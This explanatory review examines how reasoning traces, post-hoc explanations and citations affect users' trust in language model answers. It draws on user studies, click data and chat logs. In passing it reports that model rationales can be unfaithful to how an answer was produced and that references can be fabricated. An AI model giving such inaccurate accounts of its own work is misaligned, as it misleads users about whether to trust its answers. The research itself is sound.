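# Explanations, answer quality and access to sources: what makes people trust language model outputs

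## What counts as an explanation, and when is trust well placed?

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. People use them mostly through chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, to answer questions, check facts and work through problems. Some of the answers are wrong, and wrong answers usually read as smoothly as right ones. A chatbot may also show reasons for its answer, some version of the working that came before it, and links to web pages. Developers and users often assume that this material helps people decide what to believe.

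Explainable AI, the research field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, is older than chatbots. It began with narrow expert systems, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes as reliable but opaque. The task was to win users' trust in systems that could not explain themselves in terms users understood. A language model writes fluently and will produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one. The question has therefore shifted from whether people trust the system to whether they trust it when they should.

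### What a user may see beside an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much a town's population grew between two censuses, and it answers 12%. If the user then asks why, the model may write that the town absorbed a suburb and opened a university. This is a post-hoc explanation, a justification that the model writes after answering. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Here the trace might contain two remembered population figures, a division, a false start and a correction. Such traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and many products instead show a shortened rewrite called a trace summary. Post-hoc explanations, traces and summaries are all rationales, meaning text that a model gives in support of its answer, whether or not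 the text describes how the model got there.

Other additions point outside the model. A citation might link to the statistics office's page on the town. A quoted passage shows the reader the relevant line of that page, and the raw data, here the two census tables, lets the reader redo the division. Researchers who study source access ask whether users can open this kind of material and whether it helps them. One advantage over a rationale is that the census table does not depend on the model's output. If the model gets a population figure wrong, the trace, the summary and the answer can all repeat the error and so agree with each other.

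Palod and colleagues' own experiment shows how loosely a rationale can be connected to the answer it supports. They took answers to hard science and mathematics problems from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and showed some participants its full trace. Others saw a summary written by GPT-4o-mini. Another group saw an argument by DeepSeek V3 that R1's answer was correct, and another saw V3's arguments both for and against it. Because V3 had no part in producing the answers, its arguments, whether good or bad, could not be a record of how R1 reached them.

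### What current products show

The leading commercial developers do not provide the full trace through their APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses to call a model. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, its API never returns the raw chain of thought, only a summary written by a separate model. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, even the summary is hidden unless the programmer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. Google offers summaries that programmers can switch on for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. Anthropic, at least, used to disclose more. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary.

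Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, show more of their chain of thought. According to *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's guide to its V4 models, the thinking mode is on by default and returns the chain of thought in a separate field alongside the answer. Researchers disagree about whether OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models show their full reasoning. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) chose gpt-oss-20b for an experiment in *Explaining Too Much?* on the grounds that it openly exposes complete traces. Palod and colleagues say that these models show readable "commentary" text distinct from the actual intermediate tokens, and suspect that some of it may be post-hoc. The two groups may be describing different parts of the output. An experiment's finding about "full traces" therefore holds only for the text its participants saw.

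Members of the public may not see everything a programmer can retrieve. Fernandes and colleagues note that ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down element. Users who don't expand it see only the answer.

ChatGPT's answers from a web search may include citations, according to OpenAI's public help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Users can select a citation to open the page, or point to it on desktop to preview the page. Where a Sources button appears, it opens a list of the cited pages and other relevant links. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and check that it supports the answer. The button may be getting harder to find. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* reported a version in which users must first open a three-dot menu, though it was not clear whether OpenAI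 was testing this or rolling it out to everyone.

Gemini also has a Sources button and links within the text, but not on every response. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes the links as leading to sources "and related content", which may include public websites, uploaded files or the user's own email. A user may reasonably take a link under a claim as evidence for it, but the linked page may be further reading rather than the basis for the answer.

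### Why an answer is right, and how the model got there

People use "explanation" for two different things, a reason to think that an answer is correct and an account of the process that produced it.

Suppose a model is asked to multiply 17 by 24. It answers 408 and explains that 17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, and the two sum to 408. Anyone who can follow those steps has an excellent reason to accept the answer, even if the model actually computed it another way. If the model had instead picked up the number from a similar exercise in its training text and said so, that true explanation would be a poor reason to believe the answer is right.

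Mothilal, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) reviewed the technical literature in *Reasoning About Reasoning* and found that some researchers say a model reasons only if it faithfully followed the steps given in its output, while others judge by how convincing that output looks to people. Faithfulness usually means the degree to which a rationale describes what led the model to its answer. Palod and colleagues call an explanation presented as doing this a provenance explanation. They observe that people often take reasoning traces for provenance explanations, although researchers have evidence that rationales can be unfaithful.

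The kind of explanation a person needs depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know whether 408 is right needs steps they can check, whether or not the model used those steps to get the answer. A bank that wants to know whether a model turned down a loan because of the applicant's surname needs to know how the model actually reached its decision. A sensible-sounding financial justification doesn't meet that need, even if it would have supported the same decision. Someone who lacks the knowledge to check the steps and can't look inside the model can judge only whether the explanation is plausible, which guarantees neither correctness nor faithfulness.

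Most user studies do not consider whether a trace is faithful to the model's computation. Fernandes and colleagues openly set that question aside and study how a trace affects people's judgement. This is a fair way to study users, but such experiments cannot show whether a more faithful trace would have served them better.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, the degree to which a person believes the system or its answer is correct. Researchers usually measure it with rating scales. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) separate trust from trustworthiness, which consists of properties of the system such as competence and reliability. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the answer or acting on it.

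People often rely more on a model when they trust it more, but not always. A student with ten minutes left may copy an answer while doubting it. An accountant may trust a model and still recompute every total because a mistake would be expensive.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means adopting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, so neither high trust nor heavy reliance is good in itself. Overreliance is adopting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. An interface can reduce one by increasing the other, so a single number for trust is a poor measure of whether people rely on answers appropriately.

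Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in Britain to judge 15 outputs each from a system that classifies skin lesions. Participants separately rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, but struggled to distinguish between the three. Adding more rating questions to a survey may therefore measure the same general impression several times.

### The measures

To find out whether reliance is appropriate, researchers show participants answers they already know to be correct or incorrect and record which ones each person accepts. In some experiments, accepting an answer means adopting it as one's own. In Palod and colleagues' study, it meant judging the answer correct, and participants received a 25-cent bonus for each judgement they got right.

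Say that the set contains C correct and W wrong answers, and that a participant accepts c of the correct ones and w of the wrong ones. Then:

- Agreement with correct answers = c / C
- Agreement with wrong answers = w / W
- Discrimination = c / C − w / W
- Share of accepted answers that are wrong = w / (c + w)

Discrimination runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 for someone who accepts every correct answer and no wrong one, and 0 for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin. Palod and colleagues call the last measure on the list false trust, and they point out that a person can keep it low simply by accepting very little. It also depends on the system's accuracy. A user who accepts everything has a false-trust rate of 30% with a system that is right 70% of the time and 50% with one that is right half the time. Comparing false-trust rates across studies is therefore risky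 unless the systems were equally accurate.

Experimenters often set the model's accuracy far below that of a good current assistant. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four correct and four wrong answers, and the models in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment were right on five of ten problems. With a nearly perfect system, people who trust everything are nearly always right, so an experiment can't show whether explanations help. When exactly half the answers are wrong, the share of right judgements equals (1 + discrimination) / 2, so a participant who judges 60% of the answers correctly has a discrimination of 0.2. Such low accuracy makes the experiments less realistic, because participants see far more errors than they would in ordinary use.

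Older measures of advice-taking often don't account for whether the advice is correct. One of them, Weight on Advice, measures how far people shift towards the advice they receive. Palod and colleagues report that Schemmer and colleagues objected that this does not show whether people can tell good advice from bad, and proposed measuring reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately.

A yes-or-no decision hides how sure the person was, so many studies also ask for confidence as a percentage. Write pᵢ for the stated confidence in answer i, as a number between 0 and 1, and oᵢ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For n answers:

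- Calibration bias = (average of all pᵢ) − (average of all oᵢ)
- Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A positive bias means overconfidence. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, because the gap is always 0.5.

A user's confidence can have zero bias, meaning that on average it matches the system's accuracy, even if the user can't tell which answers are wrong. If 70% of a system's answers are correct, a user who reports 70% confidence in every answer has zero bias and a Brier score of 0.21. A user who reports 85% for each correct answer and 35% for each wrong one also has zero bias, but a Brier score of about 0.05 (lower is better). Fernandes and colleagues distinguish bias from metacognitive sensitivity, which is the extent to which high confidence goes with correct judgements and low confidence with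 incorrect ones. They measured participants' confidence in their own final responses, while other researchers ask how likely the model's answer is to be correct, and the two measures should not be mixed.

### An invented example

A hypothetical system gives 100 answers, 70 of them correct. With a plain interface, users accept 60% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. When the developer adds explanations, both rates rise by 20 percentage points. The table compares this equal rise with two other ways total acceptance could have grown by the same amount.

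| Interface | Accepted, of 100 | Correct accepted, of 70 | Wrong accepted, of 30 | Discrimination | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51 | 42 | 9 | 0.30 | 18% |
| Explanations, equal rise | 71 | 56 | 15 | 0.30 | 21% |
| Explanations, rise on correct answers only | 71 | 62 | 9 | 0.59 | 13% |
| Explanations, rise on wrong answers only | 71 | 42 | 29 | −0.37 | 41% |

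With the equal rise, users trust the system more and accept 20 more answers. Their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones is unchanged, with discrimination still at 0.30.

Suppose next that the developer's researchers had asked only for a trust rating, and that the rating rises and falls with how often people accept answers. It would go up by the same amount in all three versions with explanations, even though the explanations greatly improve users' judgement in one, leave it unchanged in another and seriously damage it in the third. The researchers could not use the rating to distinguish these cases, because it contains no information about which answers received the extra trust. For this reason, Ventura and colleagues criticise global trust ratings that are detached from evidence of performance. A larger sample or a better questionnaire would not solve the problem. The researchers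 would have to know which answers were correct and record what people did with each.

An equal rise can still have a practical effect. In the example, users judge 63 answers correctly with the plain interface (they accept 42 correct answers and reject 21 wrong ones) and 71 with explanations. Accepting more answers helps them because most of the answers are correct. If only 30 of the 100 answers were correct, the same 20-point rise would cut the number of correct judgements from 67 to 59. A banner telling people to accept more answers could have produced either result without any explanations.

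Whether users benefit also depends on the stakes. For the system that is right 70 times in 100, the equal rise in acceptance leads users to accept 14 more correct answers and 6 more wrong ones. They are worse off if the harm from acting on a wrong answer is more than about 2.3 times the benefit of acting on a correct one, which is easy to imagine for a drug dose but hard for a film recommendation.

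## Do analysts judge an AI tool by its rationales or by its results?

Qualitative data analysis means finding patterns in interviews, survey comments and similar material. Analysts attach short labels, or codes, to passages of text, group the codes into broader themes, and collect both in a codebook with supporting quotations. An analyst reading customer interviews might code one complaint as "emails go unanswered" and another as "nobody called back", then put both under the theme "customers feel ignored".

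People who build language model tools for drafting codebooks usually assume that the model should justify its codes. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, reviewed 118 papers on automated coding to find out what users need. Their first design goal is to provide reasons and evidence for how the system assigns codes, and they list 57 papers in support. But what analysts rely on when they use a tool may differ from what users and researchers ask for.

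In *MindCoder*, Gao, Shu and Yeo (2025) describe a tool that gives rationales at every stage. They concluded that most analysts judged the tool's trustworthiness by how good and meaningful its results were. Only analysts familiar with the limitations of language models valued detailed rationales, and even they preferred to go to the data and consulted the rationales only when necessary.

### What MindCoder shows its users

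Gao and colleagues first interviewed eight practitioners about an early prototype. The practitioners disliked having to compare the model's text with the original to check that nothing had changed or gone missing. One said he needed constant quality checks because language models often lie to him. Another worried about missing some of the data and having to go through it all again. The practitioners wanted the software to do this checking so that they could spend their time on interpretation, and they wanted to choose how deeply to engage. One user-experience researcher needed only a first draft to start a discussion with her team before she went into the data herself.

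The finished tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. It splits the transcripts into passages, groups similar passages into codes, and groups the codes into subthemes and themes. At each stage, a panel headed "What LLM Did" describes how the model grouped the material and why. A self-critique sorts the codes into those the model is most confident about, less confident about or finds ambiguous. Both the description and the self-critique are post-hoc explanations, because separate prompts generate them after the model has made the groupings. Users can also open the original interviews with the coded excerpts highlighted, see which parts of the text the codes cover, rename codes, write new instructions and keep notes, but the tool doesn't require any of these steps.

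Gao and colleagues tested how much of the original wording survived the first stage. If A is the set of words in the source text and B the set of words in the coded passages, their measure, called Jaccard similarity, is:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score equals 1 when the two sets are identical. It averaged 0.896 across six kinds of text but only 0.663 for meeting transcripts, probably the closest of the six to interviews. Gao and colleagues consider the lower figure reasonable because speech contains unstructured expressions that analysts would not want to keep. The test measures missing and altered words, so a tool could score 1 and still put every passage under the wrong code. The researchers also did not test whether the codes the model labeled ambiguous were the weakest.

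### Twelve analysts and two tools

For the main study, Gao and colleagues recruited 12 people with some experience of both qualitative analysis and language models. Six rated themselves intermediate in qualitative analysis, four expert and two novice. Each used MindCoder on one pair of short interviews and Atlas.ti AI Coding on another. Atlas.ti is a commercial program for qualitative analysis. Its AI function also uses an OpenAI model, and it generates codes with one click and shows them next to the original text. Half the participants started with each tool, and the researchers balanced which pair of interviews went with each tool. Participants had about 25 minutes to produce each codebook. They did not know which tool the researchers had built.

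Afterwards they rated both tools on five-point scales. The table lists some of the statements and how many of the 12 participants agreed with each.

| Statement, in short | MindCoder | Atlas.ti |
|---|---|---|
| I could decide how much to be involved | 10 | 8 |
| It was transparent | 10 | 7 |
| It made me reflect on the AI's results | 9 | 7 |
| My own changes were meaningful | 9 | 7 |
| It was trustworthy | 7 or 8 | 7 or 8 |
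| The results were meaningful before I interpreted them | 5 | 5 |
| It was efficient | 7 | 9 |
| I engaged closely with the original data | 7 | 9 |

The questionnaire ratings are weak evidence on whether rationales affect trust, because none of the differences between the tools was statistically significant. More people found MindCoder transparent, yet about the same number trusted each tool, which would suggest that rationales matter little for trust. But the transparency gap was three people. Even if exactly three participants changed their answer between the tools, all in MindCoder's favour, three changes would all go the same way by chance one time in four.

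Equal trust is also hard to interpret. MindCoder's rationales may have had no effect on trust, or they may have raised it while users' greater distance from the interviews lowered it by as much. With 12 participants, a moderate effect in either direction could easily go undetected.

The ratings don't fit neatly with the idea that trust depends on results, either. Only five participants found the tools' results meaningful before interpreting them, while seven or eight called the tools trustworthy. So at least two people trusted each tool without finding its unedited output meaningful. They may have been judging the codebook as they had corrected it, or they may have meant that the tool did what it appeared to do.

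### What the analysts went by

The case that analysts judge a tool by its results rather than its rationales therefore depends mainly on the interviews. Gao and colleagues report that participants inferred trustworthiness from other qualities, such as how useful the information was, rather than describing it as a separate criterion. A master's student in computing trusted MindCoder more because it gave richer information than Atlas.ti, whose one-word codes were not enough. A doctoral student in psychology and management trusted both tools because the codes visibly corresponded to the transcripts. A doctoral student in human–computer interaction said trust mattered less to her because she would go through the transcripts by hand anyway.

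One participant, an undergraduate in data science and AI, said "I won't really read everything about the rationale" because of a lack of time. The student added that the rationale would be very useful if there were a need to understand more about the AI's analysis.

These comments are more varied than the conclusion Gao and colleagues draw from them. They name one participant who based their trust on the usefulness of the information, one who based it on the rationale, and two who based it on whether they could trace codes back to the interviews. They don't report how many of the 12 held each view, so "most analysts" is their overall reading of the conversations. That reading may be good, since they heard all the conversations, but the published remarks support the importance of the source text at least as well as that of the results.

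"Results" here also means results as the analyst sees them. Two competent people can produce different codebooks from the same interviews, so there is no answer key for measuring how often users accepted good codes and rejected bad ones. The computing student equated quality with detail, but a detailed code can still misrepresent what an interviewee meant. Some errors are clear enough to check, such as an invented quotation or a passage that contradicts its code, but Gao and colleagues did not plant any such errors or count how many their participants caught.

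Studies of similar tools give the conclusion some support. *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (2026) describes participants' "conditional trust" in ChatQDA, a tool that runs on the user's own device. They valued it for surface-level extraction but doubted the nuance and consistency of its interpretations. Their trust apparently depended on how well they thought it did each task.

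In *DeTAILS* (2025), 18 researchers used another coding tool on discussions from Reddit. It displayed explanations and quotations alongside its codes, and the explanations led some participants to trust it cautiously, though they still wanted to check its output. One expert said she would probably spend a week checking the output in a real study. Yet participants changed little during their sessions of about two hours. *DeTAILS* compared the model's suggestions with the versions participants kept, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The average was 0.90 for the initial codes and 1.00 for the themes, which means that nobody altered a theme. The scores don't show whether the suggestions were very good or people check less than they say they would, but they are a reason for caution about any finding that comes mostly from interviews, including the one about MindCoder.

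### Who valued the rationales?

Gao and colleagues say that analysts who knew the limitations of language models were the ones who valued detailed rationales. This is plausible, because someone who has seen a model invent a quotation has more reason to ask where a code came from. But the study did not measure this knowledge. The researchers recorded how often participants used language models, and nine of the 12 used them every day, including both novices in qualitative analysis. Frequent use may teach people about a model's mistakes, or it may just make them comfortable with the model.

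Gao and colleagues name eight participants who valued MindCoder as a whole and describe them as proficient in both qualitative analysis and language models. The four with concerns were the two novices and two self-described experts in qualitative analysis, one of whom used language models weekly and the other monthly. They complained mostly about the learning curve, how slowly the tool generated results and the distance from the original data. These complaints are about the tool in general, so the split does not show that experienced users wanted rationales more than others did.

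One of the novices, a master's student in data science, found MindCoder so thorough that they wondered whether they needed to intervene much. Atlas.ti's simple codes left this student more mental capacity to think about the themes. The computing student reported the opposite, that Atlas.ti made them lazier because the codes were already there. The novice's reaction is more worrying for a tool meant to encourage critical reading, because a person who can't evaluate a detailed analysis may take the detail as a sign that somebody has done the thinking. In *DeTAILS*, novices and experts did not differ significantly in how much they changed, but with only six people in each group, this is weak evidence.

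### What could account for the difference

MindCoder and Atlas.ti differ in much more than their rationales. MindCoder writes long descriptive codes, while Atlas.ti writes short labels. MindCoder also builds themes, lets users rewrite its instructions, takes longer and produces a formatted report. Atlas.ti keeps the interview visible. Participants felt they were doing different jobs with the two tools. One described summarising with MindCoder and matching codes to sentences with Atlas.ti. Any of these differences could have affected trust. To isolate the effect of the rationales, the researchers would have needed two versions of MindCoder with identical codes, one with the explanation panels and one without.

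Gao and colleagues also did not report how often participants opened or read the rationales, or how often they went back to the original interviews. MindCoder saves prompts and notes, and the researchers recorded the sessions while participants shared their screens, so they could have counted at least some of this. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) did code what users consulted, and saw four of ten biologists leave an AI tool to inspect data or results in an outside image viewer. Without a similar record for MindCoder, the claim that analysts preferred data to rationales is based only on what they said.

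The interviews that participants analysed were also short, at around 1,000 words, so rereading them took minutes. An analyst with 40 hour-long interviews can't go back to the source for every code, and might rely much more on the model's account of what it did, or on its list of ambiguous codes.

The task may matter even more. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 22 analysts had to decide whether an AI system had correctly answered questions about tables of data. Most of the answers contained errors, and participants had been warned in a practice task to expect them. The analysts began with the AI's procedure (its explanation and code) in 41 of the 52 attempts, and 18 of the 22 followed at least part of it at some point. They noticed a possible problem 31 times, and in 17 of those cases they continued mainly by examining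 the data.

These analysts were looking for mistakes, whereas MindCoder's users had a codebook to finish. It makes sense that people read an explanation more readily when checking is their whole job. The two groups also had different material to check. Program code is the calculation the computer ran, so an error in it may well be the error in the answer. MindCoder's panel is the model's later description of its own grouping, so an analyst who finds a flaw in it learns less about the codes. Even though they could see the program code, some of the 22 analysts relied on the AI's procedure and accepted a wrong answer.

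### People who receive the analysis

People other than the analyst often have to act on a codebook. One of the eight practitioners said that her interpretations went into client presentations, and another summarised customer feedback for his company's weekly meetings. Gao and colleagues argue that these readers need explicit justification even when the analyst does not.

The difference comes from what each person already knows. The analyst has read the interviews, can open them again and remembers which of the model's suggestions she rejected. A manager who receives only the finding that customers feel ignored doesn't know how many complaints it comes from, whether the model or the analyst chose the word "ignored", or whether some interviews pointed the other way. He can't compare the finding with the data, as the analyst did, so he needs the quotations and a record of how she got from them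 to the finding. Qualitative researchers call such a record an audit trail, and they expected it of each other long before they used language models.

Much of this record concerns the analyst's decisions. MindCoder's final report includes the prompts she wrote, the number of codes she asked for and her notes. The software saves the prompts and settings as she works, so a reader need not doubt their accuracy, though he might doubt the model's explanation of its own grouping.

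Gao and colleagues gave all 24 codebooks from the study to two people with no connection to the project, a doctoral student in psychology with four years' experience of qualitative analysis and a data science undergraduate with about two. These evaluators scored each codebook from 1 to 10 on six questions, including how credible it was, how well it reflected the original data and how clear the intermediate steps were. MindCoder's codebooks scored significantly higher on all six (p < .01), although the analysts who made the codebooks had trusted the two tools about equally.

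The evaluators' comments suggest some reasons. They found MindCoder's codes detailed and well structured, if sometimes redundant, and criticised Atlas.ti's as too brief or fragmented, which could confuse readers who didn't have the original interviews. The data scientist liked that the self-critiques and notes showed how the analyst and model interacted. The psychologist thought some subthemes did not fit their themes, but found the step-by-step record helpful for reviewing the mistakes.

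The scores are stronger evidence than the questionnaire, though they come from only two evaluators. A significant difference across 12 pairs of codebooks suggests that these two would prefer MindCoder's reports again, but it is much weaker evidence of what managers or clients would prefer. The question about intermediate steps favoured the tool that prints them. The codes themselves also differed, so the evaluators may have been rewarding better content as much as better documentation. Unlike the manager in the example, they had studied the interviews beforehand. The researchers did not include codebooks with known errors, such as a theme based on misplaced quotations, so the scores can't show whether the extra documentation would help the manager reject a faulty codebook.

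## Do people read explanations and open sources when they can?

Participants in Gao and colleagues' study said they seldom read MindCoder's rationales, but nobody measured how often they did. Other researchers have measured similar behaviour in much larger groups, mostly by counting clicks on web links and the messages people type after a chatbot's answer. People open a small share of the sources they are offered, and the share depends heavily on what they are doing.

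### Clicks on cited sources

Google shows an AI Overview above the ordinary results of many searches. The overview is a generated summary with links to some of the pages it cites. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew Research Center researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied what people do after seeing a results page, using a panel of 900 US adults who had installed tracking software on their own devices. The panelists made 91,121 visits to Google results pages in March 2025. The researchers collected the results for the same searches in April and found that about 18% produced an overview. They matched the links on each page with the next address the panelist visited.

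| What the panelist did next | Page with an overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | about 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The first row is poor evidence about checking, because most people who click a search result are still looking for an answer. The 1% is more relevant, because these people already had an answer and opened a page it cited. That figure is probably a little too low, since the researchers matched only the first three sources in each overview, and an overview collected in April may have cited different pages from the one the panelist saw in March. Some phone users would also have had to tap "Show more" before any source appeared.

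Overviews appear more often for long queries and for questions, so the searches in the two columns differ. Chapekis and colleagues still found the gaps in clicking and in ending the session after adjusting for query wording and differences between panelists, but their data are observational. In an experiment for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) gave more than 1,000 people a browser extension that either kept or removed the overviews at random, and observed the participants for two weeks. They report in ProMarket that an overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%.

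Chatbot users seldom leave for the web either. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, analysed browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, while OpenAI was introducing web search in ChatGPT. Users went on to an outside site from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The ChatGPT rate was higher when people were mostly browsing developer sites (13.6%) or academic sites (12.9%) around the same time. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit from ChatGPT to an outside site in ten months. But ChatGPT answers some questions without searching the web, and Shi and colleagues could not tell which sessions had sources to open, so the rate for sessions with sources must be higher than 5.4%.

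In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that readers clicked sources much more often on The Washington Post's website. In autumn 2024, the newspaper ran an experiment with 37,561 readers and showed some of them an AI answer above their search results, citing up to five articles. About 14% of those readers' searches led straight to a cited article. People who search a newspaper's site presumably want to read its articles, so many of those clicks may have had nothing to do with doubting the answer. Even in an experiment, people may not look at sources; in one by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 189 of 308 participants never clicked one.

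### A click is not a check

Lee and colleagues point out that readers may click to get more detail, verify a claim or fill a gap in the answer, and that readers who don't click may be satisfied or may have lost interest. Click counts don't distinguish these cases. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a tool for assessing whether an algorithm is fair, which showed explanations when users hovered over or clicked on parts of the screen. How often participants did so was unrelated to how well they understood the tool. Some hovered to explore because they were curious and others to get help because they were confused, and the logs looked the same. Some participants who skipped the explanations overestimated how well they understood the tool.

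People can also check an answer without opening its sources. They may know the subject, run the code, ask a colleague or type a new search. A panelist who doubted an overview and searched again would appear in Chapekis and colleagues' data as someone who continued to use Google. The 1% therefore measures how often people open the sources in an overview, and is little evidence of how often they check by other means.

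Not opening a source is often reasonable, too. Someone who wants to know which year a film came out loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong. The click rates would be more worrying if they were equally low for medical or legal questions, but none of these studies reports separate rates for high-stakes and low-stakes questions.

### Questions and objections in conversations

Some checking happens in the chat itself. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, collected 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message. They drew on ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and on WildChat, which holds conversations from ChatGPT users who agreed to take part. A language model then labeled each reply:

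- Checking means asking for evidence or confirmation without offering a different answer, as in "Are you sure?"
- Challenging means disputing the answer or proposing a correction.
- Accepting means carrying on without visibly doing either.

Biswas and Lin counted 368,644 replies in which users engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation. Users checked or challenged the answer, which the researchers call scrutiny, in 28.7% of these replies.

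This figure is far above the click rates, but it is not the share of all answers that people question. It falls to about 22% when measured against all 489,283 replies, and answers that got no reply are missing from the data. Someone who read an answer, believed it and closed the window is therefore not counted as accepting it. The records also contain no clicks, so they miss anyone who checked an answer by opening a source in another tab. People may be more inclined to share conversations in which the chatbot got something wrong.

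The labels seem fairly good. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging ones, though nobody measured how many cases the labeling model missed. The labels record a modest kind of verification. If a user asks "Are you sure?", any reassurance comes from the model that may have made the mistake, and a user who challenges an answer may be wrong.

Users' tasks predicted their reactions better than the features of the answers did, although neither predicted them well. Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, Biswas and Lin identified the tenth with the most scrutiny, where users questioned roughly 70% of the answers or more. This group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information,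 but only 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that users learn at once that technical advice was bad when their program crashes, but get no such signal when a paragraph is weak.

After adjusting for topic, answer length, the model and other factors, Biswas and Lin found that the odds of users checking an answer rather than accepting it were 1.83 times as high when it contained a refusal as when it didn't. The odds were 1.23 times as high for answers that suggested verifying something and only 1.10 times as high for those that expressed uncertainty. Refusals were slightly more strongly associated with challenging an answer rather than accepting it, at 2.09 times the odds. These associations don't show that the wording caused the reaction, because a chatbot may hedge more on difficult questions, which people would have queried anyway.

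When people were looking for information, they also checked and challenged answers with a reasoning trace more often than answers without one, with ratios of 1.23 for checking and 1.38 for challenging. In WildChat, however, users challenged answers with a trace less often (0.86). Neither collection records whether anybody opened the trace, so these ratios don't show whether people read it and found faults in it.

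Users often had no source to open. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written web address, while 31.9% appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority. When an answer mentioned research without a link, the user had to ask for the source or take the claim on faith. The software that detected such appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time, but the gap is too large for its errors to explain. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw on screen.

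Users also question work less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, found that when Claude produced a document, a program or something similar, people were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning than in other conversations. Users may ask fewer questions because the work looks polished, but Anthropic notes that they may instead be testing it elsewhere, for instance by running the program.

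### What people say they do

People appear more diligent in surveys. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are false but plausible outputs. Among the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the outputs, 51% said they verify them selectively and 11% said they never do.

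A quarter of the participants said they decided whether to check an answer by the likely consequences of a mistake. One checked when the answer "really has to be correct", as in a university essay. Another was more likely to check when an error would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical and when they could not judge it from their own knowledge. This last reason would lead people to check most in subjects they know least about, but Ryser and colleagues found signs of the opposite. Only a few participants explained why they did not check, and the researchers attributed most of their reasons to a lack of knowledge. One of these participants had thought ChatGPT was reputable.

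Another person wrote, "I trust that the information was taken from valid Google sources". This person was reassured by sources they had not opened and that may not have existed. Citations can therefore affect trust even when few people click on them. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people tended to trust answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, but usually lost trust once they checked them. A rationale could work in the same way if its length or mere presence suggests that somebody could check the answer.

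Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users. Of these, 67.3% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. People who trusted chatbots more did not report checking less (the correlation was 0.01). Pyae takes this to mean that people check out of routine, whether or not they trust the chatbot. It could also be that one question about trust and one about checking are too crude to detect a connection.

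There are reasons to doubt these figures. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said that they always verify but also admitted to relying on the model's summaries uncritically. The survey showed them an example of a hallucination, which lowered some people's trust and may have made checking seem the right answer to give. Other surveys yield very different numbers. In one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Ryser and colleagues mention, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. The surveys and the click data do not strictly contradict each other, because they cover different people and "verifying" may include briefly considering whether an answer is plausible. But a log of 91,121 page visits is better evidence of how often people open the material beside an answer than their recollections are.

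### Reasoning panels and what experiments leave out

The major chatbot developers do not appear to have published how often users expand the collapsed panel that shows a model's reasoning. OpenAI regularly releases statistics on ChatGPT, but these cover things like conversation topics and whether people are asking questions or requesting work. Until fairly recently, few users would have had a panel to open. In August 2025 Willison quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%.

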